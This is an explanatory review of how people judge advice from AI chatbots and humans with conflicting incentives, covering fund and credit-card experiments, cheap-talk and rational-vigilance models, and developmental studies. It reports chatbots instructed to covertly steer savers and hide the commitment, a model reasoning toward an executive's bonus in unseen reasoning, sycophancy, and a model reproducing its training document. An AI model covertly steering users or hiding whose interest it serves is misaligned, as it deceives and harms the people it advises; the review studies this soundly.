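# Human vigilance toward AI advisors whose interests differ from the user's

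## What epistemic vigilance is and how an AI advisor's interests can diverge

Epistemic vigilance is psychologists' term for the mental processes people use to guard against misinformation from others. Part of it is asking what an advisor stands to gain, which is harder to work out when the advisor is a chatbot. Suppose a saver asks her bank's chatbot which of two index funds to buy. Both funds track the same stock index, but the bank earns more if she picks Fund A. The chatbot recommends Fund A in friendly, fluent prose and gives only true reasons.

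*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment on a choice of this kind. Fund A charges 2 units on every payment and 9 percent of the final value, while Fund B charges 6 units and 3 percent. Suppose the saver makes six payments of 100 units. With Fund A, 98 units of each payment are invested and she keeps 91 percent of their final value, so each payment is worth 89.18 units before the index moves. With Fund B, each is worth 91.18. Market movements multiply both numbers by the same factor, so Fund B leaves her with more money whether the index rises or falls. Fund A is therefore a dominated option, meaning that it is worse than another option in every possible outcome. For payments of 45 units, Fund A is better (39.13 against 37.83), and the two funds are equal at about 67 units. Few people would see this at a glance, so the saver has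 a good reason to ask for advice.

### Competence, motive and content

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, proposed that humans have "a suite of cognitive mechanisms" aimed at the risk of being misinformed. In their account, a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best by choosing the message most likely to produce it, whether or not that message is true. These aims often overlap but seldom match exactly. Vigilance can target the source of a message or its content, and a reliable source has to be both competent and benevolent. A listener therefore has to judge the source's competence, the source's benevolence and the content of the message, and each judgment needs different information.

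Competence vigilance means checking whether the advisor knows the subject. This requires a track record, or at least some sign that the advisor has access to the facts. When Greubel and colleagues asked the chatbot's underlying model which fund was better, without instructing it to promote either, it picked correctly for 99 percent of a thousand randomly drawn amounts. The saver benefits from that skill only if the operator, the company that deploys the chatbot and sets its instructions, lets the chatbot use it on her behalf.

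Motive vigilance is attention to what the advisor wants and stands to gain. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who can generally be trusted on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". Her knowledge is the same in both cases, and only her stake changes. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* divides motive further into incentives (what the advisor gains from each choice) and intentions (how far the advisor cares about the listener's interest, which formal models call benevolence). The saver would need to know that the bank earns on her choice, which fund pays it more, how much more, and how far the chatbot puts her interest before the bank's. Savers in the bank version of the experiment knew only the first. The researchers told them that a participant in the bank's role would get a bonus depending on their choice,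 but didn't tell them how large it was or which fund would trigger it.

Content checking tests the advice itself against what the listener knows and the reasons given for it. To do this, the saver needs both fees, the size of her own payment, and some idea of how to combine them. Sperber and colleagues argue that people limit the effort this takes by using the few background beliefs they have already called up to understand the message. Someone who has never compared a fixed fee per payment with a percentage of the final value has no belief that would conflict with the recommendation. True reasons can also mislead, such as the fact that Fund A puts more of each payment into the market.

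These jobs affect each other. When advice contradicts something a listener believes, she can reject the advice, revise the belief or think less of the source, and her opinion of the source strongly influences which she does. A saver with a faint hunch that Fund B is cheaper will probably drop it if a machine she considers a disinterested expert tells her otherwise.

Researchers disagree about how much of this people do unprompted. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the sentence was true or false. Distracted participants later tended to remember the false sentences as true, which suggested that the mind accepts a statement first and doubts it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues replied that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. They cited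 a 2005 experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in which automatic acceptance disappeared when the falsity of a statement, such as "Patrick is a good father", had implications for the participant. They compare people's vigilance to that of someone walking down a crowded street, who trusts the other walkers but still keeps some watch on them, mostly without noticing.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned the theory's basic tenets. Sperber (2013) replied in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, defending the view that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. The 2010 paper is more a framework than a set of proofs, and it describes several of its own assumptions as "rather speculative". If Sperber is right, listeners keep speakers honest by being able to catch them, so a bank is under less pressure to be honest when its chatbot's slanted advice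 leaves no visible trace.

### Four ways the interests come apart

A divergent incentive is anything that makes an advisor, or whoever controls it, better off when users choose against their own interests. Such incentives can arise in at least four ways with AI advisors.

The most familiar conflict of interest arises when a sponsor pays the operator or the operator has its own products to sell. Robo-advisors, automated portfolio services that appeared in the United States around 2008, are an early example. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), their makers presented the technology as a neutral application of financial theory, but many platforms, particularly those of large financial institutions, also earn money from affiliated funds and from moving clients' idle cash into accounts that pay below-market interest. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) adds that firms may design even the sign-up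 questionnaire to sell premium services. Chatbots can promote products within the conversation itself, as with the sponsored e-books in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026).

An owner may also have a political or institutional aim and slant an assistant's advice without anyone paying for it. A party, a ministry or a media proprietor could use ordinary technical means to deploy an assistant that leans one way on a tax or a war. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rules for model behavior, allows developers and users to steer tone, format and "even point-of-view" within safety limits. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose, but this covers its own products, such as ChatGPT, and not everything that other firms build on its models.

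An institutional aim can be as small as securing one executive's bonus. In a trial from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model was asked to advise whether to discontinue a research programme. Projected operating income was $30,000 short of the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus, and discontinuing the programme would save $75,000. The model worked out that the saving would secure the bonus before it considered the long-term cost, in written reasoning that the recipient of the advice would not see. Models in these tests could mention such a bonus openly and count it as a business reason, whereas a careful human advisor would have set it aside as a conflict of interest. The paper does not conclude that the models recognised the conflict and hid it.

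Training can also make an AI advisor's interests diverge from the user's. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and people do not always rate the truest answer highest. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, connect sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with a user's false beliefs, to training that puts user satisfaction first. If a saver says she likes Fund A's low commission, the chatbot may agree simply because she said so, without the bank having planned it. Training that aims to keep users engaged raises a related problem. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) observes that a human adviser's commission is distinct from the advice she gives, whereas an assistant's engagement metric is closely coupled with the target that its training optimises, and current methods struggle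 to separate the two. OpenAI says it intends to optimise for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

Finally, a model can learn an aim that nobody chose. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the company's intentions for its model Claude, likewise warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match them. If a bank rewarded its chatbot for every conversation a customer marked as resolved, the chatbot could learn to favour whichever fund takes less explaining. Because no one profits from that bias, a saver would not discover it by asking who profits.

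### How an operator's interest gets into the answer

Except in that last case, "the AI's incentive" is mostly shorthand for a company's interest. The chatbot in the fund experiment earned nothing. The participant playing the bank received £2.50 if the saver took the fund the chatbot promoted, and a few lines of instructions directed the chatbot to serve that interest. Training can do the same, as when a company that depends on returning users trains its model to keep them talking. Herweg similarly says in the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) that what matters is "the objectives built into the AI system and the economic interests behind it". The bank's customer therefore has to judge a company she is not talking to, whereas Joan has the knowledge and the stake and gives the sales talk herself.

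Most commercial chatbots run on a general-purpose language model, to which the operator adds a system prompt, a block of text that the model processes before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see. OpenAI's rules assign a level of authority to instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of these rules in 2024, says that a developer's instructions should take precedence over a user's when the two conflict.

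Greubel and colleagues print their chatbot's full prompt, which contains no sales arguments. They instruct the chatbot to "subtly steer" an undecided saver toward the assigned fund, never to deviate from that fund, and never to mention the commitment. In the bank version, a saver who sensibly asks about the bank's payment gets a prewritten answer that the chatbot has no information about the exact amount or structure.

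Users rarely get to read an AI advisor's system prompt. Lawfare notes that Anthropic publishes its system prompts while other labs keep theirs private, and that prompts can change rapidly. A bank that builds on a lab's model also writes its own prompt, which the lab's disclosures would not include. The effects of training are even harder to inspect. In the blog post *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got a newly released Claude model to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic had used the document in training and later published a full version more than ten times as long as the model's published prompt. A chatbot's answers also reveal little about its instructions. ProMarket reports that chatbots instructed to steer shoppers use slightly more positive and emotional language. Linguistic analysis can detect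 this difference, but a shopper with one conversation and nothing to compare it to would have trouble noticing it.

### Detection, discounting and calibration

Steering means pushing a user toward an option because it serves someone other than the user. Vigilance toward steering has three parts. Detection is noticing that the advice is slanted, and in which direction. Discounting is giving the advice less weight because of the advisor's motive. Calibration is discounting by the amount the motive warrants.

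The saver can manage any one of these and miss the others. She detects the conflict but fails to discount the advice if she reads a notice that the bank earns more on Fund A, regards that as normal for a bank, and buys Fund A anyway because the explanation was so clear. She discounts without detecting anything if she distrusts every bank on principle and marks down whatever the chatbot recommends, with no idea whether it favours a fund or which one. She may also spot the push toward Fund A and buy Fund B out of annoyance. That turns out to be the better choice if she is paying in 100 units at a time, but if she is paying in 45, she ends up with about 3 percent less than Fund A would have given her. And a person who gives all chatbots half weight out of habit is well calibrated only by luck, when she meets one that deserves half weight.

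A good purchase is therefore weak evidence of motive vigilance, because the saver could have worked out the fees herself without considering the bank's motives.

How much a user should discount a recommendation depends on how much it would have changed if the facts had been different. In the fund experiment, a random draw decided which fund the chatbot promoted. The recommendation itself therefore carried no information about which fund was better, and anyone who knew the set-up should have given it no weight, while still using any correct fee figures in the same answer. A bank that let its chatbot favour Fund A only when the two funds were almost equally good would deserve nearly full trust. If the chatbot recommended Fund B, against the bank's interest, that interest would be a reason to believe it more. Incentives can also count in an advisor's favour whichever fund it recommends. A bank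 that took the same small share of the user's final balance on either fund would gain when the user gained. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* found that a larger incentive raised trust when advisor and listener shared the pay-off.

A user who distrusts all advice is badly calibrated too. Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. Wu and colleagues argue that when some sources are reliable and others deceptive, a person can't learn by trusting them all blindly or by dismissing them all. Distrusting all advice feels safe because the harm it does is hard to see. The saver who ignores the chatbot still has to choose a fund, and more than a third of the experiment's participants who had no advice chose the worse one.

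## Formal models of discounting interested advice

Working out how far to discount advice requires a model of how the advisor chose it. Economists have built a model of how much two people can tell each other when their interests differ and both know by how much. Cognitive scientists have built a model of what a listener should conclude from a single recommendation, and have compared its answers with the conclusions people actually draw.

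### Why a biased advisor can convey only coarse information

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a game in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends her a message. She then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the game "cheap talk" because messages don't directly affect either player's payoff and the receiver can't check them. The sender's bias, b, is the gap between the action he wants her to take and the action that is best for her. Both players know b.

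In one example, a financial adviser has a client who wants to know what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. The client's loss is (a − θ)², where a is the share she invests, so she wants a to be as close to θ as possible. The adviser earns a fee on the fund and wants her to invest b more than she should, so his loss is (a − θ − b)². If b = 0.1, he wants a client who should invest 30 percent to invest 40 percent.

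If the client believed any exact figure the advisor gave her, he would say 40 when the truth was 30. If she learned to subtract 10 points, he would say 50. Whatever correction she settles on, he gains by exaggerating a little more, so she can never reliably learn the exact truth from his figures.

Coarse messages avoid this problem, because exaggerating them would make the client invest too much even for the adviser. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, give the solution for b = 0.1. The adviser says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. A client who hears "low" knows that θ lies between 0 and 0.3 and invests the midpoint, 0.15. If she hears "high", she invests 0.65. If θ is 0.25, the adviser wants her to invest 0.35. She would invest 0.20 less than that after "low" and 0.30 more after "high", so he does best to say "low", which is true. If θ is exactly 0.3, he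 wants her to invest 0.4, halfway between the two amounts, so he doesn't mind which message he sends.

The same reasoning limits the number of messages. At every dividing line, the adviser's preferred action must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two neighbouring intervals, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1 the difference is 0.4, and the lengths of three intervals would total more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. The whole range has length 1, so the maximum is two. At b = 0.25 the second interval would have to be 1 longer than the first, which leaves no room for the first. At that bias or above, the adviser's words carry no information. Smaller biases allow finer distinctions, with up to four messages at b = 0.04 and seven at b = 0.01.

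This vagueness leaves both players worse off. The client's expected loss is about 0.083 with no advice, 0.031 with "low" and "high", and zero if she knows the truth. The adviser's expected loss is 0.041 with the two messages, but would be only 0.01 if he could tell the truth and be believed. The client in this model is perfectly vigilant and draws the right conclusion from every message, but she can't recover what the adviser leaves out.

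The receiver may do even worse. If she ignores everything the sender says, he has no reason to say anything meaningful, and that arrangement is also stable. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both players expect to do best with the largest possible number of messages, and that the receiver gains as the players' preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such arrangements exist, so the theorem still stands.

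A chatbot user is unlikely to know the chatbot's bias, b. Blume and colleagues describe a 2003 variant by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver is unsure of the sender's bias. In this variant, a sender whose interests match the receiver's can reveal low values exactly, but not high ones, because the receiver can't distinguish its high reports from those of a biased sender. An honest adviser therefore loses some credibility, but only on recommendations that a biased adviser would also make.

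Language models acting as senders have revealed much more than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the true value, the bias b and the payoff rule, and collected more than 39,000 messages. The models usually stated the true value plus b. At b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of the numbers they reported were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows b can subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. In laboratory studies, human senders have also often revealed more than the theory predicts.

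Some of the models could play strategically when prompted. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory allows, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages. The other models did so in at most 0.5 percent. The receiver in this test was also unusually well informed, because it was a statistical procedure that learned the models' offset from messages paired with the true values. A user with one recommendation and no record of past ones cannot estimate how much to subtract.

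### A listener who reasons about motives

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, modeled the listener's side by extending the Rational Speech Acts framework, a mathematical account of how people read more into words than their literal meaning. For example, a dog owner says "my pet barks" and not "my pet is a mammal", because a mammal could also be an elephant. In the framework, the speaker chooses words by imagining how a literal-minded listener would interpret them, and the actual listener infers from those words what the speaker had in mind. Earlier versions treated the speaker as either fully cooperative or trying to deceive, while the new model also allows anything in between.

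It has three steps. First, the speaker attaches a value to each action a that the listener might take:

R_joint(a) = λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

R_L is what the action is worth to the listener and R_S is what it is worth to the speaker. Benevolence, λ, runs from 0 for a speaker who cares only about his own reward to 1 for one who cares only about the listener's. Suppose a user is choosing between two credit cards. Card B is worth 3 more to her than Card A, but her advisor earns 10 if she takes Card A. With λ = 0.6, Card A scores 0.4 × 10 = 4 and Card B scores 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the advisor wants her to take Card A. With λ = 0.8, the scores are 2 and 2.4, so he wants her to take Card B.

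Next, the speaker chooses what to say. The probability that he picks the message u is

P_S(u) ∝ exp{β_S · Σ R_joint(a) π(a | u)}

where π(a | u) is the chance that a listener who takes him at his word would respond to u with action a, and the sum runs over all the actions. The number β_S sets how reliably he picks the message that serves him best. If a trusting listener always follows his recommendation and β_S is 1, the advisor with λ = 0.6 recommends Card A about 90 percent of the time. If β_S is 0, he picks at random.

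Finally, the vigilant listener runs this process in reverse:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) P(R_S) P(R_L) P(λ)

The listener considers each combination of what the options are worth to her, what they are worth to the speaker, and how benevolent he is. She weights each combination by how plausible she found it beforehand and by how likely the speaker would be to say what he said if it were true. She then sums over the speaker's possible motives to get a belief about what the options are worth to her.

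The speaker in this model expects a naive listener, so a vigilant listener reasons one step further than the speaker does. In the cheap-talk game, each player fully anticipates the other. An operator that tests different wordings on thousands of users and keeps the ones that sell would be harder to guard against than this model's speaker.

The main prediction is an effect that causal reasoning researchers call "explaining away". Someone who sees water on her window may think it is raining. If she then notices that the sprinkler is on, rain becomes less likely, because the sprinkler accounts for the water. This holds even if the sprinkler comes on at random, regardless of the weather. Similarly, both a card's quality and a commission can lead an advisor to recommend it. Learning of the commission makes high quality less likely, even if good and bad cards pay commissions equally often. The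 listener can therefore discount the recommendation without believing that the advisor profits at her expense.

In simulations by Oktar and colleagues, a listener discounts interested advice less if she believes the speaker is benevolent. The listener has three options, each worth 0 or 1, and hears from the speaker that one of them is worth 1. If she thinks he is purely selfish, she learns nothing from this. The more benevolent she believes he is, the closer her estimate comes to 1, and she trusts a fully altruistic speaker whether or not he stands to gain.

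### A worked case with two cards

A simplified version of the credit card choice shows roughly how large these effects are. Each card is equally likely to be the better one. The advisor is honest and recommends the better card with probability λ, set here to 0.6. (In the full model, λ is the weight he gives to the user's interest.) Otherwise he is selfish and recommends whichever card pays him, or picks at random if neither does.

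In 100 hypothetical consultations, Card A is the better card in 50. Without a commission, honest advisors recommend Card A in 30 of those 50, and selfish advisors, who pick at random, recommend it in 10. Selfish advisors also recommend it in 10 of the 50 cases where Card B is better. Of the 50 recommendations for Card A, 40 are therefore right, or 80 percent.

Now suppose the user knows that the advisor earns a commission on Card A. Selfish advisors always recommend it, so advisors recommend Card A in all 50 cases where it is better and in 20 where it is worse. Of these 70 recommendations, 50 are right, or about 71 percent. Only honest advisors recommend Card B, so all 30 recommendations for it are right.

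If she knows that one of the cards pays a commission but not which one, the selfish advisor's choice is effectively random to her, and the figure returns to 80 percent. With a partial suspicion, the figure is somewhere in between.

| What the user knows | Chance that Card A is better if the advisor recommends it | Chance that Card B is better if the advisor recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither card pays a commission | 80% | 80% |
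| Card A pays a commission | 71% | 100% |
| One card pays, and either is equally likely | 80% | 80% |
| One card pays, and it is 75% likely to be Card A | 75% | 88% |

A disclosure that mentions a commission without naming the card, like the notice in the bank chatbot experiment, can therefore reduce trust only by lowering λ, the user's opinion of the advisor. To match the effect of naming Card A, it would have to lower λ from 0.6 to about 0.43. The user's trust would then be miscalibrated in a different way, because the user would also discount recommendations for Card B, which deserve complete trust. Experiments are needed to show how people respond to real disclosures.

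Users who always follow the advice get the worse card in 20 of the 100 consultations, with or without the commission. Without the commission, 10 of these users end up with each card, but with it all 20 end up with Card A. A user who looks only at how often an advisor is right would not notice the difference.

Discounting also makes no difference to the user's choice unless she has her own view. In every row of the table, a user who knows nothing else should take the card the advisor recommends. But suppose she has compared the cards and thinks Card B is 75 percent likely to be better. If an advisor without a commission recommends Card A, her estimate that Card A is better should rise from 25 to 57 percent, and she should switch to it. If the advisor earns a commission on Card A, her estimate should rise only to 45 percent, and she should stay with Card B. Motive vigilance is therefore most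 useful to someone who has also done some content checking.

The simplified model leaves out the size of the payment. Its selfish advisor recommends Card A as readily for ten dollars as for a thousand, whereas in the full model a larger commission can sway a more benevolent advisor.

### Testing the model on people's judgments

Oktar and colleagues first tested the model on 77 people in a credit card scenario. Participants discounted recommendations more as the recommender's bonus grew, and less if they considered the recommender altruistic. When strangers recommended the card, participants' ratings of it dropped below neutral. They were allowing that the card might be bad for them, a possibility the simulation had left out.

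*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two larger experiments with American participants recruited online. The first had 626 participants and three scenarios, about a credit card, a house and a medical prescription. In the credit card scenario, participants imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had researched the options and recommended a card. The recommender received a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The other two scenarios also had four advisors and four levels of incentive. Participants judged all 16 combinations, rating on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the recommended option was much better for them than the alternatives. Afterwards they rated how much each advisor cared about them and how desirable each incentive was, and the researchers used those ratings as the model's inputs.

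Larger incentives lowered participants' belief in the recommendation, and benevolence reduced this effect. Across the 16 combinations, the model's average predictions correlated with participants' average judgments at .96 for the credit card, .94 for the house and .99 for the prescription. The mean correlation for individual participants was lower, at .60.

These high correlations do not establish that people reason the way the model describes. The researchers also tried a much simpler rule that subtracts the incentive from the advisor's benevolence. It fitted the judgments slightly better overall, though both explained about 32 percent of the variance. The full model did better only at predicting how the effect of a bonus shrinks as the advisor becomes more benevolent.

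The second experiment, with 555 participants, separated the two accounts by making advisor and listener gain together. In the card scenario, they now split the referral bonus equally. In the house scenario, commissions were high for urgent sales at steep discounts, and in the medical one, drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Listeners who simply subtract incentives should still trust a well-paid advisor less, while those who reason about why the advisor recommended the option should trust him more.

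Participants trusted him more. The model's predictions correlated with their average judgments at .96 in all three scenarios, while the subtraction rule's correlations were −.59 for the card, −.21 for the house and −.49 for the prescription. A rule that adds the incentive would have worked here but failed in the first experiment. The researchers accept that people may still switch between two simple rules depending on the situation, but argue that switching would help people only insofar as it approximated the model's answer.

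The researchers also gave participants a lot of help in seeing that the interests were shared. They explained the arrangement, asked a question about it, told participants whether they had answered correctly, and explained it again. They excluded 83 people who had not understood. The experiment is good evidence that people can use this information once they have it, but much weaker evidence that they would work it out themselves from a commission schedule.

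### What vignettes with stated incentives cannot show

Participants in these experiments did not have to detect the advisor's interest, because they read who would gain, from which option and how much, right before making a judgment. They also judged the same recommendation with bonuses of $0, $10, $100 and $1,000. This comparison makes the bonus hard to overlook, and someone who hears one recommendation from one advisor doesn't have it.

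The results also provide little evidence about calibration. A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so participants' answers could correlate almost perfectly with the model's even if they discounted advice only half as much as they should. The researchers also fitted three of the model's parameters to participants' answers and took its values for benevolence from participants' own ratings, so if someone overestimates how much a friend cares about her, the model does too. Because the cards, houses and prescriptions were imaginary, no one could check whether a participant had given a recommendation the weight it deserved.

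Real advisors also give listeners other things to notice, such as their manner. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, created an incentive that predicted when speakers would lie. Judges who knew about the incentive could tell lies from truths almost perfectly. In a further experiment, however, people sometimes passed over perfectly diagnostic information of this kind and relied on behavioural cues that did not distinguish liars from truth-tellers. A chatbot's fluent and friendly prose might similarly draw attention away from its operator's incentives, but the vignettes could not test this because they contained no conversation.

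Wu and colleagues also tested language models as listeners. On the same card, house and prescription scenarios, GPT-4o's judgments, for example, correlated with the rational model at .91. The models then read transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed, and rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the sponsorship deal to the channel. The correlations fell below .2. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised most of the correlations, though none went above about .31. The models also did better on short transcripts than on long ones. People may cope better with sponsored videos than the models did, but a listener who succeeds when incentives are stated will not necessarily succeed when she has to infer them from a sales talk.

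### What a listener has to know

To use the model, a listener needs to know or guess several things about her advisor, including which option pays him. In the two-card case, this is the difference between 71 and 80 percent. A chatbot user seldom has this information, which may exist only in the system prompt or in the operator's contract with a sponsor. She may suspect that a bank's chatbot favours the bank's own products, but that doesn't help her if the bank earns money on both options, as it does with the saver's two funds.

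A chatbot user also needs to know how much the operator earns from her decision. Participants in the vignettes knew whether a referral was worth $10 or $1,000, but operators have little reason to tell users what they earn.

Benevolence is harder still to estimate. Participants in the vignette study could draw on a lifetime of dealing with strangers, friends and partners, and they rated the people closest to them as the most benevolent. A chatbot user has no comparable experience to draw on. A new prompt from the operator can change how far the assistant prioritizes the user's interests without changing its manner, so two assistants built on the same model may sound alike but warrant very different values of λ.

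Whether a large incentive should lower or raise the user's trust depends on how the advisor's gains relate to her own, as the second experiment showed. A subscription service that loses customers when its advice turns out badly shares some of her interest, but one that earns a commission on each sale may not. Many services sell subscriptions and earn commissions, and she would have to judge which incentive matters more for the question she is asking.

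The listener must also have some idea of what else the advisor could have said, which matters most when everything he says is true. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, modelled speakers who persuade by selecting truths, such as an investigator with drug-company funding who reports that some patients improved and omits that most did not. Simulated listeners who assumed that the speaker meant to inform them learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easily misled by persuasive ones. Vigilant listeners considered what the speaker could have said instead, which brought them closer to the truth even with purely persuasive speakers, although they took longer. The saver who hears that Fund A puts more of each payment into the market can be vigilant in this way only if it occurs to her that the chatbot might have mentioned the fee on the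 final value.

A user who lacks these facts can still use guesses, since the model can take probabilities for R_S and λ as well as known values. Her conclusion will then depend mostly on those guesses. If she believes that a machine has no stake in her decision, she has set R_S to zero for every option, and even a perfectly rational listener with that belief would not discount the advice for motive.

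## Experiments with human advisors who have a stake

People have dealt with one another all their lives, so experiments with human advisors give a baseline for judging how well people handle advice from AI. Many of these experiments pay participants according to their decisions, which lets researchers measure choices as well as stated beliefs.

### How children learn to doubt an interested speaker

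Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, ran three studies with children aged three to five. Even three-year-olds preferred the testimony of a kind speaker to that of a mean one, though a child can do this without any idea of what a speaker gains by lying. Children did not understand until the age of four that a speaker whom the researchers called a liar was saying something false. At about four, they also began to recognise a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive them, and this ability improved until about six.

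Three-year-olds have particular trouble when their only informant is a rival. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes a 1999 game by Couillard and Woodward in which children looked for a sticker under one of two bowls. An adult always pointed to the empty bowl and kept the sticker if the child guessed wrong. The experimenters called this adult "tricky", and the children found out after each round where the sticker was, but after ten rounds the youngest had still not learned to pick the other bowl. Mascaro and Morin argue that children of this age have most of the abilities they need but expect people to be honest. Three-year-olds do reject a confident statement that contradicts what they have seen or remember, so children check some of what they are told before they become vigilant about motives.

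In *Why should I trust you?*, Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2018) tested whether older children would infer a motive from incentives alone. In the study, 47 five-year-olds and 48 seven-year-olds searched for a ball hidden in one of two boxes. In the cooperative version, the child and a co-player each won a sticker if the child found the ball. In the competitive version, the co-player won only if the child failed. After six practice rounds and questions to check that the children understood the rules, a puppet took over as co-player. It watched the experimenter hide the ball and then, without being asked, told the child to look in the wrong box.

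Among five-year-olds, none of the 24 with a cooperative puppet mistrusted the hint, compared with 6 of the 23 with a competitive one. Among seven-year-olds, the numbers were 1 of 24 and 11 of 24. More than half of the seven-year-olds with a competitive puppet believed it, even though they knew it would benefit from their mistake. Children had done better in a 2014 study by Sher, Koenig and Rustichini, where almost all seven-year-olds did the opposite of what a rival suggested. But in that study hints were part of the game, and the children knew the informant could choose to give a false one. The studies differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a child can know the incentives and still not think to use them.

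One false hint changed the children's behaviour. In the next round, 20 of 23 five-year-olds and 22 of 24 seven-year-olds mistrusted the competitive puppet. But 13 of 24 five-year-olds and 21 of 24 seven-year-olds also mistrusted the cooperative puppet, which had nothing to gain by misleading them. The children were reacting more to the bad result than to the puppet's motive.

In *The Development of Cynicism*, Mills and Keil (2005) studied how children judge self-interested claims. Sixty children aged about six, eight and ten heard stories with unclear endings, such as one about a race, in which a character made a claim either for or against his own interest. The older children discounted the self-serving claims and accepted those against self-interest. A second experiment asked children to explain why a claim had turned out to be false. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological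 Society's magazine, even six-year-olds tended to call a false self-serving claim a lie and a false claim against self-interest a mistake. Only twelve-year-olds often said that the speaker's wishes had biased him without any intent to deceive.

Universitat de Girona's *Trusting the vigilant* describes experiments with children aged four to seven. The children trusted informants presented as liars or as having antisocial intentions less than informants presented simply as mean. From the age of four or five, they also made use of other people's vigilance, and were more likely to trust someone who had earlier seen through a dishonest source than someone who had been fooled by one.

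### How much adults discount a known conflict

Adults trust a claim much less when told that its source has a conflict of interest. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) showed economists and a representative sample of Americans short descriptions of research findings and varied what the authors stood to gain. On average, a conflict reduced trust in an economics paper's conclusions by 30 percent. Even the most eminent group of economists reduced their trust by 25 percent.

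The type of conflict made a large difference. Trust fell by 28 percent if the author had been an expert witness for a private plaintiff, but by only 15 percent if he had testified for the US Department of Justice. It fell by 42 percent if he was looking for a job with an organisation that benefited from the findings, and by 52 percent if a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the results. The size of a payment mattered less. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37 percent, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44 percent. Barrios and colleagues take this as a sign that respondents suspected motivated reasoning more than outright corruption. People may also find it hard to judge how much influence a given sum buys.

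The 30 percent figure understates how much less weight readers give a conflicted paper than a clean one, because readers already suspect that some authors have conflicts. In the *American Economic Review*, 59 percent of papers from 2022 and 2023 had at least one author with a conflict. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about the authors gives a paper a weight of 100, averaging over conflicted and clean papers. If 59 percent of papers are conflicted and she gives those a weight of 70, she must give clean papers about 143. A conflicted paper then gets about 49 percent of the weight of a clean one, in line with the estimate by Barrios and colleagues of less than half.

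Barrios and colleagues also checked these discounts against actual bias, which few studies of vigilance can do. Earlier work had found that central bank employees report larger benefits from their banks' bond-buying programmes than other economists do. Barrios and colleagues calculated how much readers should discount those papers, and their respondents' discounts were close to that amount. In medicine, the right discount depends heavily on the study's method. Among randomised trials, the odds of reporting a statistically significant result are 1.3 times as high with industry sponsorship as without it, but among observational studies they are 22.4 times as high. A reader who knows only that a drug company paid for a study can't tell which ratio applies.

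People are also more suspicious of strangers' conflicts of interest than of those in their own field or their own doctor. Economists who study competition between firms were less troubled than finance specialists by an expert witness's antitrust paper, while the finance specialists were more lenient than those economists toward a consultant's paper on a trading strategy. In a 1998 survey, many patients accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine that they affected their own doctor.

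These answers came from survey questions that made the conflict obvious. Peer reviewers, who decide whether real papers deserve publication, seem to make much less use of the same information. Maderer (2019), in *Study*, reported for Carnegie Mellon University that telling journal reviewers about authors' conflicts had no effect on their recommendations or on their ratings of methods, conclusions and objectivity. Perhaps the reviewers relied on the manuscript, which the survey respondents did not have. But a manuscript may not reveal the choices that a sponsor influenced.

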